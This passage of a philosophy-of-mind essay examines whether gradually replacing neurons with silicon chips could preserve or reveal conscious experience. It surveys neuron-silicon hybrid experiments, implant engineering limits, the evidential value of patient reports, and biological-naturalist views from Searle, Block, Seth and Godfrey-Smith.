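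A percentage of neurons is a rather poor measure of progress, though, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. Judging by people with cerebellar damage, a surgeon could replace six billion neurons there and barely affect experience. The same number would be more than a third of the roughly 16 billion in the cortex. A useful experiment could also be much smaller. If colour experience depends mainly on a patch of cortex the size of a postage stamp, the surgeon would have to replace roughly 50 million neurons. That would still take about 49,000 Neuralink implants, all in the area of the stamp.

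### Coarse and fine matches

Each working substitute matched the original on what the experimenters chose to measure: a rhythm in the lobster, the timing of bursts in the culture, and a blink in the anaesthetised rats. These matches are coarse, since the device preserves one result under the conditions of the experiment. In a fine match, each part would respond as the original would to any input, including untested ones. Chalmers needs a match fine enough to determine everything the person is disposed to do, so success under a few test conditions is not enough.

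Engineers often have good reasons to prefer a coarse match. Rob Elson of the San Diego team said in the UCSD press release that they could replace the neuron "without getting lost in the details". A device succeeds if it moves food through a stomach or helps a patient remember a face, whatever happens inside it. But *Optimized Real-Time Biomimetic Neural Network on FPGA for Bio-hybridization* argues that replacing a damaged network will require detailed models of its neurons and synapses, fitted to recordings. The medical and philosophical goals may therefore converge to some extent, though doctors need only as much detail as it takes to make the patient well.

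All the substitutes leave out glia. Glial cells called astrocytes clear away used neurotransmitter and stray potassium, which affects how easily nearby neurons fire. Almost all the substitutes also lack slow chemical signals. Some artificial synapses respond to dopamine, but nobody has built them into a substitute neuron that works in a living circuit. None of the devices can grow, either. A living neuron extends new fibres, adds synapses and drops others, while an electronic one can reach only the cells near its electrodes.

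These omissions may do more harm than imprecise timing, because every substitute shares them. Suppose a living neuron gets input from 1,000 artificial ones, each wrong by one unit. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the total is typically off by about 32 units, the square root of 1,000. But if none of the 1,000 neurons responds to a particular hormone, their errors may all be in the same direction, which would put the total off by 1,000 units. An experiment with a single substitute would hardly reveal the problem, since it adds only one wrong input among thousands. A design that works well for one neuron could therefore fail badly at 7 percent replacement.

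Living cells may also compensate for a poor substitute by adjusting their own synapses. This is useful in a patient, but it means that a restored function is partly due to the remaining tissue. As replacement proceeds, fewer living cells are left to make such adjustments.

### The boundary between chip and cell

In Chalmers's story, most of the interface eventually disappears, because neighbouring chips can communicate digitally. At the end of the series, the only remaining converters connect the silicon brain to the body.

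Laboratories are stuck at the beginning of this process, where every connection needs a converter. Chiappalone and colleagues call the interface the key element of two-way communication between living and electronic parts. A typical cortical neuron has several thousand synapses, so a chip that replaced just one neuron, synapse by synapse, would need more contacts than a Neuralink implant has. Computing power is less of an obstacle. *An FPGA Platform for Real-Time Simulation of Spiking Neuronal Networks* (Pani, Meloni and colleagues, 2017) reports simulating 1,440 simple neurons on one chip in real time, each connected to all the others, so one chip could already run more artificial neurons than a Neuralink implant has electrodes.

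The interface would also get harder before it got easier. Suppose that chips have replaced a fraction $f$ of the neurons, scattered through the brain, and that neurons connect to one another at random. A connection needs a converter if it has a chip at one end and a living cell at the other. The share of connections like this is

$$2f(1-f)$$

When one neuron in 14 is replaced, 13 percent of connections need a converter. The share peaks at 50 percent when half the neurons are chips and falls to zero when all of them are. Joe, the halfway case in the fading qualia argument, would therefore be the hardest person in the series to build.

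Real neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so a surgeon could avoid many converters by replacing whole regions instead of scattered cells. Only about 200 million fibres run through the main bundle between the brain's two halves, so giving Joe a silicon hemisphere would be one good way to build him. He would still need about 200,000 times as many contacts as Neuralink's implant provides, and more for the fibres that run down to the rest of the brain and the body.

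Wires that penetrate the brain can pick up the spikes of individual neurons but damage the tissue they pass through. Electrodes on the surface do less harm but mostly record the average activity of many cells. Zhang (2026) explains in *Chinese scientists create record-smashing brain implant electrode array* that stiff metal electrodes also rub against soft tissue, causing inflammation and then scars, so the signal gets worse from year to year. The new array Zhang describes is as soft as the brain and worked for 18 months in animals.

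Older electrodes can last longer than this might suggest. In *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn and colleagues, 2026), most of the arrays in 14 people continued to decode intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. But decoding a movement requires only enough neurons to tell what the person is trying to do, and engineers can retrain the decoder when some drop out, whereas a substitute neuron has to stay in contact with the particular cells its predecessor connected to. The long-term safety of implants is also uncertain. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) finds that studies are small, sometimes include the same patients, and often lack complete follow-up.

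Engineers are looking for ways around these limits. *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* (Nurmikko, 2026) reviews silicon chips the size of a grain of sand, each of which works as a separate wireless sensor or stimulator. The chips don't need a cable, but they do need power from outside the skull, and each one senses or stimulates a group of neurons rather than a single neuron.

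Living neurons could also make the contacts, as in Science Corporation's biohybrid implant. Neuralink received a patent on a similar design in November 2026, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). A camera reads the activity of the added cells, and a light makes them fire. In the patent's experiments, three of seven mice learned to respond to signals sent by light. In Science Corporation's version, a grid of tiny wells held about 90,000 mouse neurons, one in each. About half the wells still held neurons three weeks later, and five of nine mice learned to report the light signals.

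Such implants put living neurons where the thought experiment puts silicon. In principle, a surgeon could remove the implants once chips had replaced the cells they connect to, just as Chalmers's converters disappear. Until then, a biological naturalist could also credit the implanted neurons with the patient's experience.

### Which obstacles are engineering problems

The cases show that electronic components can work as part of living circuits. Lobster neurons and cultured rat neurons responded to such components and influenced them in return. The cases also show that a circuit can keep its coarse function when electronics replace part of it, since electronics restored a rhythm in the lobster and carried signals across a cut in the hippocampal slice.

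In 1995, Chalmers pointed to artificial limbs, predicted artificial eyes, and saw no reason why a prosthetic neuron should be impossible in principle. Four years later, the San Diego team had a crude one. It shows that silicon can do some of a neuron's work in a living circuit, which few of Chalmers's opponents denied. Searle, for example, imagined a patient whose brain is half silicon and who behaves normally.

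Chalmers also considers that practical obstacles may never go away, for instance because the chips don't fit in the available space. He replies that gradual replacement would surely still be possible between some other pair of systems, and that it would be arbitrary to apply the invariance principle only to those. That seems right, so slow progress in the laboratory does not count against his argument. For the same reason, a successful hybrid adds little support for it unless the silicon matches the neurons' function in fine detail and the tissue matters to experience.

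Removal, two-way coupling and a graded series look like engineering problems. Experimenters can already silence cells and couple a few of them to electronics, and a graded series would mostly require repeating those steps on a vastly larger scale. Match is only partly an engineering problem. Once someone has chosen the grain at which a device must match a neuron, engineers can measure how far the device falls short, but they can't learn from measuring it which grain experience depends on. Central location raises a similar difficulty, because theories of consciousness differ on which tissue is central.

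Many people could report on their experience, but no surgeon would remove healthy cortex to test a chip. The most likely first subjects are people who will lose the tissue anyway, such as epilepsy patients having the source of their seizures removed. Engineers could record from that tissue for days before the operation and build a substitute from the recordings. But an exact copy would reproduce the seizures, and a healthier substitute would not be a functional isomorph. Even an ideal patient's report might settle little, because the patient would say the same things with a perfect match as with the original tissue.

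## Whether a replacement experiment could detect a loss of experience

Suppose a surgeon could carry out the switching experiment that Chalmers imagined. An attentive volunteer looks at a red apple while the surgeon flips the switch, and says that nothing has changed. If the volunteer would say this whatever happened to the experience, the report is no evidence about whether the experience changed. Chalmers, however, expected the volunteer to be more convinced than ever that function determines experience, and thought the evidence would be hard to dispute.

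### The same words either way

Bayes's rule makes the difficulty exact. Let $R$ be the report that nothing changed. Then

$$\frac{p(\text{persists}\mid R)}{p(\text{fades}\mid R)} = \frac{p(R\mid \text{persists})}{p(R\mid \text{fades})}\times\frac{p(\text{persists})}{p(\text{fades})}$$

The last fraction is the odds before the experiment. The fraction before it, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the report should change those odds.

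People sometimes imagine changes, so suppose this volunteer answers "no change" on 95 percent of trials when nobody touches the switch. A perfect copy sends the rest of the brain the same signals the neurons would have sent, so the figure is still 95 percent when the silicon is in control, whether experience persists or fades. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.95, or 1, and someone who started at 60 to 40 in favour of persistence stays there, even after a thousand more trials. Hesitations, reaction times and facial expressions don't help, since a perfect copy preserves those too.

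If the copy is flawed, the volunteer might say that the apple has turned pale. A biological naturalist can take this as a sign that experience is fading, but anyone who thinks that experience follows function would also expect a change, because the flawed chip sends the wrong signals. If those signals make a person complain 80 percent of the time, they do so on both views, and the likelihood ratio is again 1. For the same reason, reports from cochlear implant users who hear a difference between their ears don't favor either view. Improving the chip doesn't help, because it removes the complaints along with the functional differences.

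### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks an experiment of this kind is worth doing anyway. Schneider (2016) sets hers in 2045, at a company called I,Brain that gradually replaces parts of ageing brains with microchips. The version in her later book starts with a tumour in a part of the brain that supports consciousness, according to *Artificial You*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine. That is closer to how a real trial might begin.

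The patient stays awake while surgeons replace part of the brain with a chip, and checks whether anything has gone missing, such as a piece of the visual field. If something has, the engineers try another chip. In a talk about her book *Artificial You*, Schneider imagines them giving up after ten years, and would take that as strong evidence that conscious machines can't be built from such chips. If the patient notices no loss, chips of this kind can support experience in principle, though a particular machine made of them might still have the wrong architecture.

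Schneider doesn't assume the perfect match that Chalmers stipulates, and she thinks it is probably a mistake to expect brain chips to be functional isomorphs. Her test can therefore have more than one result, which makes it more informative than the experiment with the apple. Suppose three views about silicon each start with a one-in-three chance of being true. Suppose also that engineers have a 75 percent chance of making a chip that passes within ten years, unless silicon's failings are bound to show.

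| View of silicon | Before the test | After ten years of failure | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can support experience | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| It can't, and the patient notices the loss | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| It can't, and nobody notices | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

A pass rules out the view in the middle row, and some people hold views like it. Searle considered a version of the story in which the silicon patient slowly becomes paralysed, and someone who thinks that experience acts on neurons in ways no chip can copy would also expect a failure. So a pass should make silicon experience seem somewhat more likely to anyone who took such views seriously. But no result changes the relative odds of the views in the top and bottom rows, and Chalmers's argument tries to refute the view in the bottom row.

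Failure is also weaker evidence than Schneider suggests if brain chips are very hard to make. If the engineers had only a 10 percent chance of success to begin with, ten years of failure would raise the middle row from 33 to just 36 percent. A reader of the blog that published Schneider's 2016 piece suggested that a chip might have experience of its own that never becomes part of the patient's. The patient would then report a loss even though the chip was made of suitable material.

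Schneider worries about "sham qualia chips", which would fool patients into believing that their experience was intact. She replies that making one would take a deliberate and expensive effort, so people would know about it, and she proposes (not entirely seriously) a global ban. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. He seems to be right, because if silicon can't support experience, any chip that sends the brain the correct signals is a sham, even if its designers didn't intend to deceive anyone.

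### Whether to believe the halfway patient

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the chip test has an "audience problem". Schneider proposes the test because she wouldn't trust someone with an all-silicon brain who said, "I'm still conscious." But gradual replacement ends with that person. Going slowly helps only if the reports along the way are more trustworthy than the last one, and towards the end the patient is almost the same as the all-silicon subject. The test is unnecessary for people who already trust the all-silicon subject, and those who don't have no reason to believe a patient whose brain is nine-tenths silicon.

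Their illustration uses a deliberately simple model of introspection, in which one part of the brain checks on experience by sending queries to other regions and reading the replies. Suppose surgeons replace a region that normally produces the feeling of thirst with a chip. The chip answers the query just as the neurons would have, so the patient concludes, after careful reflection, that the thirst is as strong as ever. The patient would conclude this even if the chip felt nothing. Real introspection is surely more complicated, but any realistic version would also depend on signals, and the chip copies those signals.

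The objection holds even if introspection is reliable. Some philosophers hold that a proper introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, as in "I am having *this*", so it can't be wrong. On this view, a silicon subject without experience isn't introspecting at all, but we would still need to know whether a patient halfway through the replacement is introspecting or only producing the same words. A patient whose experience persists may have private evidence that one whose experience has faded lacks, but both would be equally confident, and the experimenter would hear the same sentence from both.

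Schwitzgebel applied the objection to Chalmers in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. One can start from the ordinary human, whose reports are trustworthy, and extend that trust along the series, or start from the silicon Robot, whose reports are in doubt, and extend the doubt back. The set-up gives no reason to prefer either direction. Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers that silicon isomorphs would be conscious, but on other grounds. The universe probably contains many intelligent species with very different bodies, and he thinks humans would be suspiciously lucky to be among the few made of material that can support consciousness.

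Chalmers could answer that his argument relies on the generalisation that rational, attentive beings judge their own experience roughly correctly, not on the testimony of Joe, the halfway case. If Robot has no experience, it is not an exception to this, because, as Chalmers puts it, "there is nobody in there to be wrong". Joe would be an exception, since he still has some experience to be wrong about. This gives Chalmers the principled reason for treating them differently that Udell and Schwitzgebel said was missing.

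It is less clear how much the generalisation can support. It is based on people in whom the living tissue that produces an experience also sends the signals that lead to judgements about it. If Joe's experience has faded, some of his signals come from parts that produce no experience. Schwitzgebel compares Joe to someone with excellent eyesight looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green. Nobody would expect that person to get the colour right. Schwitzgebel also agrees with the philosopher Ned Block that familiar cases offer no precedent for errors as massive as Joe's. But Joe's brain is unprecedented too, so the lack of precedent for his errors is weaker evidence than Chalmers needs.

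Schwitzgebel develops a more general form of the worry in *AI and Consciousness* (2026). The viceroy butterfly looks like the toxic monarch because predators avoid monarchs. Someone who knows this can't infer from a viceroy's wings that it is toxic, although it may be. A replacement chip fits this pattern quite well, because engineers design its output to resemble a neuron's so that the surrounding brain will respond to it as it would to a neuron. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that the chip shares the neuron's other properties, though it isn't evidence that the chip lacks them.

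### People who deny that they are blind or paralysed

The closest real cases to Joe's are those of people who deny a disability. Blindness denial, also called Anton syndrome, usually follows damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain. Patients may describe a room they have never seen and blame the lighting when they walk into a chair. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people with a paralysed left arm deny the paralysis. When asked to raise the arm, they may say they have just done so.

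The brain damage that leads patients to deny their blindness can be surprisingly narrow, so Chalmers is too quick to set these cases aside on the grounds that in a damaged system "anything goes". Some patients deny one disability while admitting another, and talk sensibly about everything else. Mogensen (2025) remarks in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers needs to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness should be much harder to believe in than a syndrome that actually exists.

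Still, other people can see that something is wrong with these patients, because the arm stays on the bed. A doctor discovers the mistake by comparing what the patient says with what the patient can do. The same comparison reveals nothing wrong with Joe, who would catch a basketball if someone threw him one. Block replies that Joe does have something wrong with him, since the processes by which he examines his experience are misfiring. Calling Joe healthy because he functions normally assumes that only function counts, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen sympathizes with this objection, though he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

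Clinicians have also found that cold water in the left ear, which stimulates the balance organs, can make some patients briefly admit their paralysis before they deny it again. An equivalent for Joe would test whether his experience had faded. But the water works by changing what the brain does, and Joe's brain already does everything a healthy one would. The patients therefore weaken Chalmers's premise, but they don't show that someone whose mechanisms all work normally can be massively mistaken, which he says is impossible.

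### When it is unclear whether there is still a brain

Mogensen tries to keep Chalmers's premise about introspection and still resist the conclusion. He starts from a biological view on which an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, involving many regions that share information. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to admirers replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. Halfway through, it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, though there is clearly no bronze of anybody else.

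In the same way, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe has his original, vivid experience of the game, though he definitely has no other experience, such as seeing tepid pink. On some theories of vagueness, "Joe sees vivid red" is true to a degree. If 40 percent of the acceptable ways of defining a brain include what is in Joe's head, the sentence is true to degree 0.4, and this figure falls gradually towards zero as chips replace more of his neurons. No single chip takes Joe from definitely seeing red to definitely not seeing it, so his experience doesn't suddenly disappear, and no one who definitely has an experience is wrong about it.

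Other philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries, which nobody can locate. They have to accept that one particular chip ends the experience. Mogensen argues that this would be less strange than it sounds. Suppose he writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing the pencil more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but it still describes brightly colored socks until it is too faint to be a sentence and describes nothing. Similarly, an experience might keep its full content until whatever carries that content can no longer do so.

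The order of replacement creates a difficulty. If the surgeon first replaces all the neurons for vision and leaves the rest alone, a biological naturalist will say that Joe still hears the crowd but has gone blind without noticing. To avoid this conclusion, Mogensen relies on holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Joe's hearing neurons work as part of a network that includes the visual chips, so if it is unclear whether that network's activity is brain activity, it is also unclear whether Joe hears anything. He says people blinded by damage to the visual cortex are different because their remaining network no longer carries visual information, so they have a complete experience without vision.

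Chalmers has defended holism, with some caveats, so he can't easily object to it. Others reject it because they think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for seeing. But that activity might never reach the systems people use to report what they see. People could then have experiences they can't introspect, which would also count against Chalmers's premise.

If Mogensen is right, there may be no fact about whether a screaming patient is in pain, just because the word "brain" has no precise boundary. Many people will find that as hard to believe as Joe's mistakes. Mogensen answers that consciousness presumably evolved by small steps, so almost everyone has to accept borderline cases somewhere. This is reasonable, though borderline consciousness is easier to accept in an ancient worm than in a person describing a basketball game. For an experimenter, his view is even more discouraging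 than fading, because there would be no dimming for the patient to detect.

### A sceptic on the operating table

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, asks what would happen if the patient were Giulio Tononi, the founder of integrated information theory, who denies that a simulated brain could be conscious. On this theory, a system's consciousness depends on Φ, a measure of how far its parts act on one another as an integrated whole. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue that an ordinary digital computer has very little Φ whatever program it runs, because each transistor depends on only a few others.

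Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical wiring, not to the material it is made of. Swapping each neuron for a chip might therefore keep the brain's feedback loops and its high Φ, so Shanahan instead has tiny robots send each neuron's inputs to an external computer and bring back the output. Software gradually takes over the connections as well.

Nobody tells the patient, "Twin Tononi", who goes on defending the theory and insisting that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his own head showing that the neurons are inactive. He could refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his view of computers. Shanahan thinks he would give up the view, because the theory starts from the claim that one's own consciousness is the one thing nobody can doubt.

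He may well do that, but it would not be evidence that he is conscious. If someone showed a faked scan to the real Tononi, whose neurons are all working, he would react in the same way, since the two are functionally identical. The scan causes the change of mind, which would happen with or without experience.

Shanahan then adds a switch that can restore the living brain. The experimenters torture the twin, switch Tononi back, and explain that on his own theory nobody suffered. Tononi can say that his memories of pain are false but horrible to have. So the experimenters offer him $10,000 to go through it again, but this time they will erase the memory before they switch him back. Shanahan bets that no supporter of the theory would accept. He is probably right, though a refusal would show only that the supporter isn't certain. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the theory still faces a one-in-ten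 chance of real torture, which is a good reason to turn down $10,000.

Near its end, the paper makes the better point that high Φ plays no part in causing people to say they are conscious, so Tononi's own claim to be conscious rests on nothing that his twin lacks. Biological naturalists face a similar problem. If a chip can lack the property they consider essential and still send the same signals, that property isn't what makes people report their experiences.

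### Parts that only replay

In 2002, Mark Bishop used gradual replacement to reach a conclusion that Chalmers doesn't want. He starts with an artificial brain that is conscious if Chalmers is right. Suppose someone records every state of every unit while the brain watches a minute of basketball, then shows it the same minute again while replacing the units one by one with parts that step through the recorded states and ignore their inputs. The activity is the same as before, but the recording now determines it. If a player missed a shot that went in the first time, the replay parts would carry on as if the ball had gone in.

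If experience can't fade out or suddenly stop when chips replace neurons, it seems that it also can't when parts that only replay recorded activity replace the chips. A mere recording would then be conscious. Functional organisation includes what each part would do if its inputs were different, and Bishop concludes that such facts can't matter to experience. He argues that without them there is no good way to distinguish a working computer from a rock that happens to pass through enough states.

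In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah quotes Chalmers's reply that replay parts gradually destroy a system's beliefs. A subject without beliefs can't be massively mistaken, so the fading argument doesn't apply. Mallah, who is a functionalist, finds two weaknesses in the reply. First, if the replay parts are all in the visual areas and the areas that form beliefs are intact, the subject still believes they are seeing. Second, opponents can use the same reply and say that silicon gradually destroys beliefs while leaving behaviour unchanged.

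Mallah's own answer is to remove parts of the brain without replacing them, while somehow supplying the cut edges with exactly the signals they would have received. For example, when a person adds 23 and 45, the whole brain works out that the answer is 68 and that there is nothing to carry. Without the part that handles the units, the rest works out that twenty-something plus forty-something is sixty-something, with nothing to carry. It gets every signal it would expect from a completed sum, so it doesn't know that it didn't add the 3 and the 5. Mallah argues that as more parts are removed, consciousness becomes more and more partial, and the remaining brain never notices.

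This example is awkward for Chalmers because it assumes nothing about silicon. Functionalists also have to accept that a conscious remnant could be badly wrong about itself while each of its remaining parts worked normally. Chalmers could reply that the remnant is not a functional isomorph of anyone, so it falls outside his premise. But a biological naturalist can describe Joe in the same terms, saying that the chips supply the right signals to the edges of a shrinking living brain and that only that brain has experience. Mallah concedes that opponents of functionalism can say this. However, they can't combine it with Mogensen's holism, which rules out an experience that survives in pieces.

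### A machine for half a brain

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, has proposed replacing one hemisphere of a person's brain with a machine connected to the living hemisphere. Each hemisphere normally handles the opposite half of the visual field, and the fibres between the hemispheres help to join the two halves into a single scene. Surgeons have sometimes cut these fibres to treat severe epilepsy, and afterwards each hemisphere can respond to things that the other doesn't see. If the person with the machine hemisphere sees a single scene that includes the machine's half, Watanabe would conclude that the machine has visual experience.

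The subject who judges the result has an entire living hemisphere, which answers part of Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection. But that hemisphere can describe only what reaches it. If the subject says that a cup on the machine's side is blue, a signal that distinguishes blue from other colours must have crossed the link. The living hemisphere may have produced the experience of blue from that signal by itself, much as living cortex does with signals from a retinal implant.

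Watanabe's defenders could reply that nobody has better evidence about their own other hemisphere. That is true, but a person's two hemispheres are also made of the same living tissue, which is an extra reason to think both are conscious. Someone who doubts machine consciousness is relying on that similarity. A failed test would also be hard to interpret, because the machine might have experience that didn't join up with the person's.

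### The best feasible experiment

A real experiment could still rule out views like the one in the middle row of the table, and it could start with a much smaller piece than a hemisphere. The volunteer might be an epilepsy patient about to have a small area of visual cortex removed. Engineers would build a substitute from recordings of that area, then silence the living tissue for seconds at a time, perhaps by cooling it, as surgeons have done with small areas of cortex in awake patients. A computer would choose one of four conditions at random, and neither the patient nor the questioner would know which.

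| Living tissue | Substitute | What the condition checks |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Off | How often the patient imagines a change |
| Silenced | Off | Whether the patient notices a loss at all |
| Silenced | Working | Whether the substitute makes up for the loss |
| Silenced | Replaying an old recording | Whether it has to respond to the scene |

The patient would compare the affected part of the visual field with the matching part on the other side, as people with an implant in one ear compare what they hear in each ear. On each trial, two pictures would appear in turn, with the switch flipped for one of them, and the patient would say which one looked different. A patient who was only guessing would get at least 60 of 100 trials right about 3 percent of the time.

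The experiment needs a control in which the tissue is silenced with no substitute. People don't normally notice the blind spot in each eye, and if a patient also fails to notice a silenced patch of cortex, their failure to notice a substitute is no evidence that the substitute preserves experience. The area must also be small enough for the patient to stay conscious throughout because, as Mogensen points out, nobody would be there to notice a brief gap in all experience. He also reports that Chalmers, who once considered the switching argument the stronger of his two, now prefers the fading one.

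Present hardware would produce a crude substitute. Even the 65,536-electrode chip described in Stanford Medicine's *Silicon Chips on the Brain* would give a substitute much less detailed input than the output it could deliver. The patient would probably notice the difference, and engineers would look for the faulty signals and correct them. A complaint would matter more if it persisted after every correction, when the engineers could no longer measure any difference between the chip's signals and the tissue's. The most likely explanation would be a difference too fine to measure. But if a search for such a difference also failed, the case for something that silicon can't copy would become quite strong.

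The trial also needs a control group whose living tissue is replaced with other living tissue. Any replacement cuts connections and disturbs nearby cells, and without this group, nobody could tell those effects from the effects of silicon. Chalmers points out that the molecular details of everyone's brain shift from moment to moment, and that if experience depended on them, it might be changing all the time without anyone noticing. A biological naturalist can answer that the material stays alive throughout these changes. A graft also replaces living material with living material, but in whole pieces of tissue.

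Such patients might eventually come from FRONT (Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue), a programme at ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research. The programme aims to use grafts of living tissue to repair cortex damaged by stroke or injury. The biologist Jean Hébert, who developed it, has also argued for replacing an ageing cortex with young tissue one piece at a time, which would be a graded series without any silicon.

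A graft needs months to form connections, and it lacks the synaptic strengths that the old tissue had acquired, so the patient has to relearn whatever was lost. A fair comparison would give the chip patients the same months of practice and match the two groups on tests of sight. If both groups then said that colours looked pale, silicon would probably not be the cause. If only the chip patients said so, silicon might be the cause, although a difference that the sight tests missed would be the more ordinary explanation. If everyone said that colours looked normal, a biological naturalist would have to believe the graft patients and doubt the chip patients, even though both groups had given the same report.

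## What the cases mean for views that tie consciousness to living matter

A biological naturalist who believed the graft patients and doubted the chip patients would have to explain what living tissue has that a chip lacks. Some leading defenders of biological views think a chip could never do everything a neuron does. Others think it might do all of it and still produce no experience. Schwitzgebel draws a similar distinction in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, and suggests reading Peter Godfrey-Smith the first way, Searle the second, and Ned Block as exploring both. Neuron-silicon hybrids are useful evidence about whether a chip can do what a neuron does, because engineers can measure what a chip does, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a chip that did all of it would still produce no experience.

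### Searle and the brain's causal powers

Searle thought that brains cause consciousness through their biology, roughly as stomachs digest food. But he left open whether a mind requires neurons. In 1980 he wrote that creatures made of different stuff might have minds too, and compared the question to whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He denied only that running a program could be enough to produce a mind.

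In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle imagined surgeons gradually replacing a brain with silicon chips, with three possible outcomes. The patient's experience and behaviour might both continue. The experience might shrink while the behaviour stayed the same, as in his example of the patient who silently goes blind. Or the experience might continue while the behaviour failed, leaving a conscious patient whose doctors take him for dead. He used these cases to argue that behaviour and experience can each exist without the other. He thought it empirically absurd to expect silicon to duplicate all of a neuron's powers, but he didn't think anyone could prove this in advance.

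The working hybrids make the third outcome look less likely as a general rule, because electronic parts have driven living cells and restored some of the cells' output. They don't help distinguish the first outcome from the second.

Searle also never identified the power in question, although he thought experiments could show whether silicon has it. A chemist can test whether an artificial leaf photosynthesises by measuring the sugar or oxygen it produces. Consciousness has no such product to measure, apart from what the patient says and does, which Searle held can mislead.

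### Block on mechanisms

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026), Block's answer depends on a distinction between roles and realizers. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, such as adding two numbers. A realizer is whatever carries out the role, which for addition might be an electronic circuit, a set of relays or a box of gears. Many theories of consciousness mention only roles. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block thinks these theories neglect the possibility that the biological realizers underneath the brain's computations are also necessary for consciousness.

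Block ties consciousness to living matter less closely than his title suggests. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that the mechanism matters, not the material. Neurons work by moving ions, and he allowed that something with similar mechanisms might use different ions, or perhaps even silicon. He also said he had no strong evidence for the biological condition, and called it "equally plausible" to its computational rival.

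On this view, a device can get better at a neuron's job without becoming a better candidate for consciousness. The electronic lobster neuron exchanged signals with living cells in both directions, but it used amplifiers and multipliers. The artificial synapse that Keene and colleagues built did far less, but it responded to dopamine from living cells by moving ions through fluid, which is closer to how a real synapse works. Block would presumably find the artificial synapse more interesting.

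One objection is that the realizers may themselves be computing something. Block replies that sufficiently small parts eventually belong to a level that isn't computational. That is probably true, but it is also true of a pocket calculator, whose transistors depend on electrons crossing a junction. The existence of such a level doesn't show that experience depends on it. Block needs a reason to pick one level over the others, because without one an engineer can't tell which mechanisms to copy.

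### Seth on staying alive

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls his view biological naturalism, a name he takes from Searle. He claims that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He allows that life might not have to be based on carbon.

Seth's argument begins with perception. On the theory he favours, the brain predicts its sensory signals, compares the predictions with what arrives, and uses the errors to improve them. A person experiences the content of the current best predictions. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to regulate the body. For example, blood pressure has to rise when a person stands up, or they would faint. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well this regulation is going.

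He then follows the regulation down into single cells. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and its own boundary, a process that biologists call autopoiesis. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars and doesn't make itself. To connect the cell to the brain, Seth uses the free energy principle, the same theory that guides the feedback in Cortical Labs' experiments. Let $s$ be the signals a system receives. Their surprisal, $-\ln p(s)$, is large when they are unexpected. The system can't measure this directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, the free energy:

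$$F = D\left[q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid s)\right] - \ln p(s) \;\ge\; -\ln p(s)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the system's estimate of the causes $x$ of its signals $s$, and $p(x\mid s)$ is the best possible estimate from those signals. $D$ measures the gap between the two and is never negative. The system can lower $F$ by improving its estimate or by acting to make its signals less surprising, as an animal does when it moves out of the cold. Seth suggests that this process and a cell's metabolism may be, in some physical sense, the same thing, though he notes that researchers still debate this.

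This is a good case for thinking that human feelings are largely about staying alive. It gives much weaker support to the claim that only living things can have feelings. Some people with diabetes wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump that together predict their blood sugar and keep it in range, and neither device is alive. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, makes the general point that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth finds it easier to defend the claim that we can understand consciousness only in light of our being alive than the claim that consciousness depends on living material. He is drawn to the second claim anyway, but says his case may be "wrong altogether".

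### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith, who writes about animal minds, mostly doubts that silicon could do what neurons do. Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks nervous systems are special, and that an artificial system would need different hardware to be as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly. In a 2016 paper he emphasised metabolism, the chemical reactions by which a cell keeps its organisation from decaying. These reactions take place in water, at a scale of millionths of a millimetre, amid constant molecular collisions, and he doubts a chip could reproduce the fine-grained processes that evolved under those conditions.

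He also emphasises the brain's large-scale electrical activity. Besides sending one another spikes, neurons together produce rhythms and electric fields that can affect how other neurons fire. A chip that takes over a neuron's spikes doesn't automatically contribute to the field. The field would hardly change if one neuron's contribution were missing, but it would if thousands were. In the experiment on the cut hippocampal slice, the chip that stood in for CA3 produced nearly normal field potentials in CA1, but only by driving the living cells there, and nothing recreated CA3's own field.

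The philosopher Rosa Cao took this line of argument further in 2022. As Seth summarises it, evolution built mental functions out of whatever cells were already doing, so each process came to depend on many others, sometimes for no good reason. Anything that could do everything a neuron does would therefore have to be much like a neuron. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a signalling gas that passes straight through cell membranes. If a puff of it spreads a tenth of a millimetre in every direction, it reaches about four million synapses, since a cubic millimetre of cortex contains very roughly a billion. A silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, in an enormous number of places.

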